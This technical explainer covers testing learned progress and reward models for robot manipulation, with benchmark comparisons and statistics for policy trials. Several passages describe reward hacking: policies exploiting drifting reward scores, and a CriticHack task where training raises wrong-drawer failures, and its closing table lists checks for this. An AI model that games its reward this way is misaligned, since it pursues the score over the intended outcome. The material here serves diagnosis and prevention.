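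Swapping the order of two video frames exposes a model that is biased towards one answer. Liang and colleagues tested one version of the LRM-8B model on neighbouring frames. It identified 75% of the falls in progress but only 17% of the rises, so it evidently classed most changes as falls.

A model that subtracts absolute scores passes this test automatically, however bad the scores are. One can instead test such a model by playing a whole recording forwards and then backwards. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the ordering score for the forward half with a score for how well the model follows the decline in the backward half. TOPReward-32B scores a video by how likely a general-purpose model considers it that the task is complete. It got 93.6 out of 100 for ordinary ordering but only 25.3 on the forwards-and-backwards test, so its scores evidently tended to keep rising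 while the video showed the task being undone.

Next, compare a chain of short predictions with one long prediction over the same stretch of video. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Predictions in the chain | Total predicted gain | Difference from one long prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Each extra prediction adds 0.03, which suggests that the model overestimates every change by 0.03, regardless of the interval's length. The real gain would then be 0.47. If the errors were random, the differences would average about zero over many recordings but vary more as the chain got longer.

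The long prediction should cover an interval within the range used in training. Scaled outputs such as Robo-Dopamine's hops need converting to changes in absolute progress before being added together.

Comparing the same towel from two camera angles is also useful. The model should predict zero change, but *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which proposes using reward models to assess robot attempts, warns that pairwise comparisons can drift between equivalent states when the viewpoint changes. Such drift could create the reward loops that a live policy exploits. However, passing the chain test doesn't show that a model measures progress, because elapsed time also adds up perfectly.

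Freezing the video for ten seconds or playing it at half speed tests whether the model relies on time. Relative progress should stay at zero during the freeze, and the slower video should give the same total gain. The freeze is an easier test than recordings of real fumbling, because VLAC's training labels were 0 whenever almost no pixels changed. VLAC could therefore pass it without recognizing when a robot moves its arm but achieves nothing.

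Another test is to hide the part of the scene that matters. Liang and colleagues used 22 videos that showed no evidence about the task. When asked whether each pair of frames showed a gain or a loss, six of seven general-purpose models predicted a gain 55% to 99% of the time. The prompt allowed only those two answers, which is a good reason to include "cannot tell" as an option.

### Real slips and recoveries

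Recordings of real failures provide the most informative offline test, especially if they come from the policy the engineer wants to improve. Someone has to mark when each error begins, when the robot starts to correct it, and when the result becomes visible. The recordings should include failed corrections, because otherwise a model that only responds to the robot's movements may appear to recognize recoveries.

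Liu and colleagues recorded three continuations of each error, in which the robot ignored it, fixed it, or tried to fix it and failed. The model's score should fall at the error and rise during an attempted correction, then keep rising if the correction worked and fall if it didn't. If the robot ignores the error, the score shouldn't rise. A model passes a recording only if its score follows the expected pattern at every stage.

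Random scores pass about 17% of these recordings, and the best model, the 8B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, passed 39%. Its scores rose during 76% of the failed attempts at recovery but fell after only 49% of them. A policy trained on these scores could learn to make corrective movements that fail.

The test should count false alarms as well as detected errors, and it should use the same smoothing as policy training. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* averages changes over five frames before classifying progress as rising or falling. This reduces false alarms but can hide a short slip.

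### Why a clock gets a perfect ordering score

A high ordering score is weak evidence that a model recognizes progress, because elapsed time alone can produce one. Liang and colleagues scored a control that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time. It got a perfect 1.000, higher than any real model, but never detected a setback. Elapsed time also gets a perfect stability score in *RoboValue*, so smoothness measures like those used for χ0 have the same weakness. In *ProgressFlip*, models with almost perfect ordering scores detected failures at close to chance, so this is a problem in practice.

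To separate elapsed time from the state of the task, Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. For each task, they listed the conditions that earned credit, such as a book being on the shelf. Annotators then marked when the robot met, missed or lost each condition, and a program converted these marks into a task score that could fall as well as rise.

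The main comparison used 131 attempts in which the task score fell at some point or ended short of completion. For each attempt, the researchers checked whether an evaluator's output correlated more closely with elapsed time or with the task score. They tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized models, seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Jev 1.14, a model that gives probabilities for fixed answers.

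Seventeen of the 27 models followed time more closely in most of these attempts. The table gives results for some of these 17 and for the models that followed time least. The ordering and setback scores come from the wider set of videos.

| Model | Ordering score | Setback detection (F1) | Attempts where output followed time more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 | 75% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.252 | 69–70% |
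| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.154 | 69–70% |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.072 | 69–70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 39% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | 0.605 | 0.226 | 37–39% |

The preference for time is weaker than these percentages suggest. For every model, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05. Time and task score rise together for long stretches even in many failed attempts, so the correlations often can't differ much. Random scores would presumably follow time more closely than task score in about half the attempts. The experiment shows that many models' scores tend to follow time more closely, but not that the models ignore the task.

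The results on detecting setbacks are more worrying. About 90% of the changes in task score were rises, so a rule that always predicted a rise got an average F1 of 0.474 across rises and falls. Nine of the 18 specialized evaluators tested with one camera did worse than this rule. Among these 18, the rank correlation between scores on ordering and scores on setback detection was only 0.38.

In one attempt, a robot returning books to a shelf knocked the shelf over, and the task score dropped to zero. The researchers plotted scores from nine models. Five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below, but the scores from PRIMO-R1 and another specialized model, VLAC-Cut, ended higher than before the accident.

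### Ranking absolute and relative models

*RoboValue*, published in October 2026, covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots, with 2,792 test recordings. Its measures fall into four groups: understanding the task, tracking progress, responding to failure and recovery, and scoring consistently. Liu and colleagues rank models given no example of the task separately from those given one demonstration.

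The table shows part of each ranking. "Repeated states" measures ordering in long tasks where the robot returns to similar-looking scenes, so a model has to track what has already happened. The overall score includes tests with different robots and surroundings, while the other columns use the standard setup.

| Model | Output | Overall | Ordering | Forward and backward | Repeated states | Failure and recovery |
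|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No demonstration** | | | | | | |
| Flora-Rewarder | Grade for completion | 53.0 | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 26.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Absolute progress | 48.3 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 32.5 |
| Robometer | Absolute progress | 32.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 24.8 |
| VLAC-8B | Relative progress | −3.6 | 28.5 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| **One demonstration** | | | | | | |
| ProcVLM-2B | Absolute progress | 32.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 24.0 | 21.3 |
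| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | Relative progress | 28.0 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| VLAC-8B | Relative progress | 23.6 | 74.3 | 63.4 | 51.1 | 15.6 |
| **Control** | | | | | | |
| Clock | Elapsed time | Not given | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Without a demonstration, the models that estimate completion or absolute progress rank highest, and the two sizes of VLAC rank lowest. With one demonstration, ProcVLM ranks highest overall because it follows instructions much better than Robo-Dopamine 2.0. In one test, the researchers kept the video the same but changed the object, action, placement or a constraint in the instruction. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 scored the correct instruction above all the altered ones in only 1.2% of recordings, compared with 51.4% for ProcVLM.

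An engineer with a single fixed task may not need this ability. Leaving out the whole task-understanding group, while keeping the benchmark's other weights, would put the relative model, Robo-Dopamine 2.0, ahead of ProcVLM by 38.6 to 28.4.

The ranking doesn't show whether absolute or relative prediction is better. Liu and colleagues used the demonstration to retrain part of ProcVLM, but gave Robo-Dopamine and VLAC images from it as a reference. The models also differ in size, training data and camera views. VLAC-8B gained 27 points from one demonstration, which shows how much the setup matters. ARM, SARM and TimeRewarder learn from recordings of the task, so they belong in a third track, which has no results yet.

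In a consistency test on a tea-set task, Robo-Dopamine 2.0 gave placing the cup a much larger gain when it came last than when it came first. Its scale probably explains part of the difference, because each score, or hop, measures progress relative to the work remaining. In a task with five equal steps, the first covers 0.2 of the remaining work and the last covers all of it, so accurate hops would be 0.2 and 1.0. Using raw hops as training weights would therefore favour late steps. Converting them to absolute progress before calculating the change avoids this.

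### Training policies that differ only in the reward model

The most important test of a reward model is whether its scores produce a better policy. A fair comparison trains one policy with each reward model and keeps the starting policy, recordings, training method and number of updates the same. If the method uses a threshold, the comparison also sets it separately for each model so that every model marks the same share of the data as good. *ProgressFlip* largely follows this design in its comparison of four reward models.

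Plain behaviour cloning on the same recordings is an essential control. Weighting each action chunk by the time that passes during it would produce roughly the same result, since chunks of the same length would get the same weight. Another useful control is to shuffle one model's scores among the recorded actions, which keeps the spread of weights but removes any link between the scores and action quality. In simulation, a policy trained on the true outcome shows how much an accurate completion signal could help.

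Next comes the question of how many trials to run. In the whiskey-sour comparison from *ProgressFlip*, the policy trained with STEAM's scores succeeded in 18 of 30 trials and the one trained with ProgressFlip's scores in 23 of 30. The success rates are 60.0% and 76.7%, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.600\times0.400}{30}+\frac{0.767\times0.233}{30}}\approx0.118$$

The observed difference is 16.7 points, with an approximate 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) of about −6 to +40 points. The trials are therefore consistent with a large improvement or a small loss. On the table-clearing task, where the counts were 19 and 27, the interval is about +6 to +47 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

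To plan a new test, a standard approximation for the number of trials per policy is

$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% risk of a false positive.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | about 353 |
| 60% and 76.7% | about 118 |
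| 60% and 80% | about 79 |
| 60% and 90% | about 29 |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 356 for the first row. Thirty trials per policy are therefore enough to reliably detect a gap of about 30 points, but most differences between good reward models will be smaller.

Success percentages can look conclusive even when they come from few trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two policies, one that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and one that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Its analysis still gives an 11% probability that the second policy is better. According to *Physical AI*, even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

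Running both policies from the same starting positions can make a test more sensitive, because only the positions where one succeeds and the other fails distinguish them. But this wouldn't necessarily make the whiskey result conclusive. Even if the higher-scoring policy had succeeded from every position where the other did and from five more, two equally good policies that differed at five positions would split 5–0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

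Stopping a comparison between two policies as soon as the gap looks large too often picks a winner that isn't better. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a test that allows repeated checking and adjusts the number of trials to how hard the comparison is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same idea to graded results, which can distinguish an attempt that nearly finished from one that failed immediately.

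These calculations compare two trained policies, but training is partly random, so another run with the same reward model might produce a better or worse policy. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests how reliable reward models remain when policies train against them, includes this variation in its error estimates by resampling training runs as well as evaluation seeds. If there is time for only a few hundred robot trials, dividing them among policies from several training runs gives better evidence about the reward model than using them all on one pair of policies.

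### Why scores and policies can disagree

A better policy doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Weighting recorded actions requires only a rough separation of useful actions from useless ones, so a model that could do little more than recognize an idle arm could still help. RoboReward, for example, greatly improved a drawer-opening policy by grading finished attempts, even though a smaller version missed almost all drops in task progress.

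Live training against a learned reward can also increase both successes and wrong-object failures, an effect for which Liang and colleagues cite *CriticHack*. In one of that paper's simulated tasks, the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, and opening the upper drawer more than 20 mm further counts as a wrong-object failure. The researchers measure both outcomes from the simulator's state, which the reward model doesn't receive. Both can rise if the robot does nothing in fewer of its attempts. Someone who counted only successes would miss that the reward model also encourages opening the wrong drawer.

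Even accurate scores may not improve a policy. The recordings may contain no better actions to imitate, or the advantage tags may not affect what the policy does. An accurate progress score can even discourage a necessary step, such as undoing a crooked fold. Zhang and colleagues warn that an accurate progress estimator may be unsuitable for controlling a robot as it works.

When the policy doesn't improve, a useful next step is to replace the reward model's scores with careful human labels on a small dataset. If the policy still doesn't improve, the problem is probably in the data, the training method or the choice of progress as the target, and a more accurate reward model is unlikely to help.

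### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises during a pause or after a drop | Reliance on elapsed time | Freeze the video, play it backwards, and test real drops |
| Both frame orders give the same sign | Bias towards one answer, or a time penalty left in | Remove the penalty and compare identical frames |
| Total gain grows with the number of predictions | Constant error in each prediction | Vary the chain length over the same stretch |
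| Score recovers while the error remains | Response to corrective movement instead of its result | Test failed recoveries |
| Work on the wrong object scores well | Weak use of the instruction | Change the object in the instruction and keep the video |
| Accurate scores don't improve the policy | No better actions in the data, nearly equal weights, or ignored tags | Inspect the weights, switch the tags, and train on human labels |
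| Reward rises in live training but success doesn't | Reward hacking | Watch the highest-scoring attempts and measure true outcomes |
| An improvement disappears when repeated | Too few trials or training runs | Calculate the interval and repeat the training |
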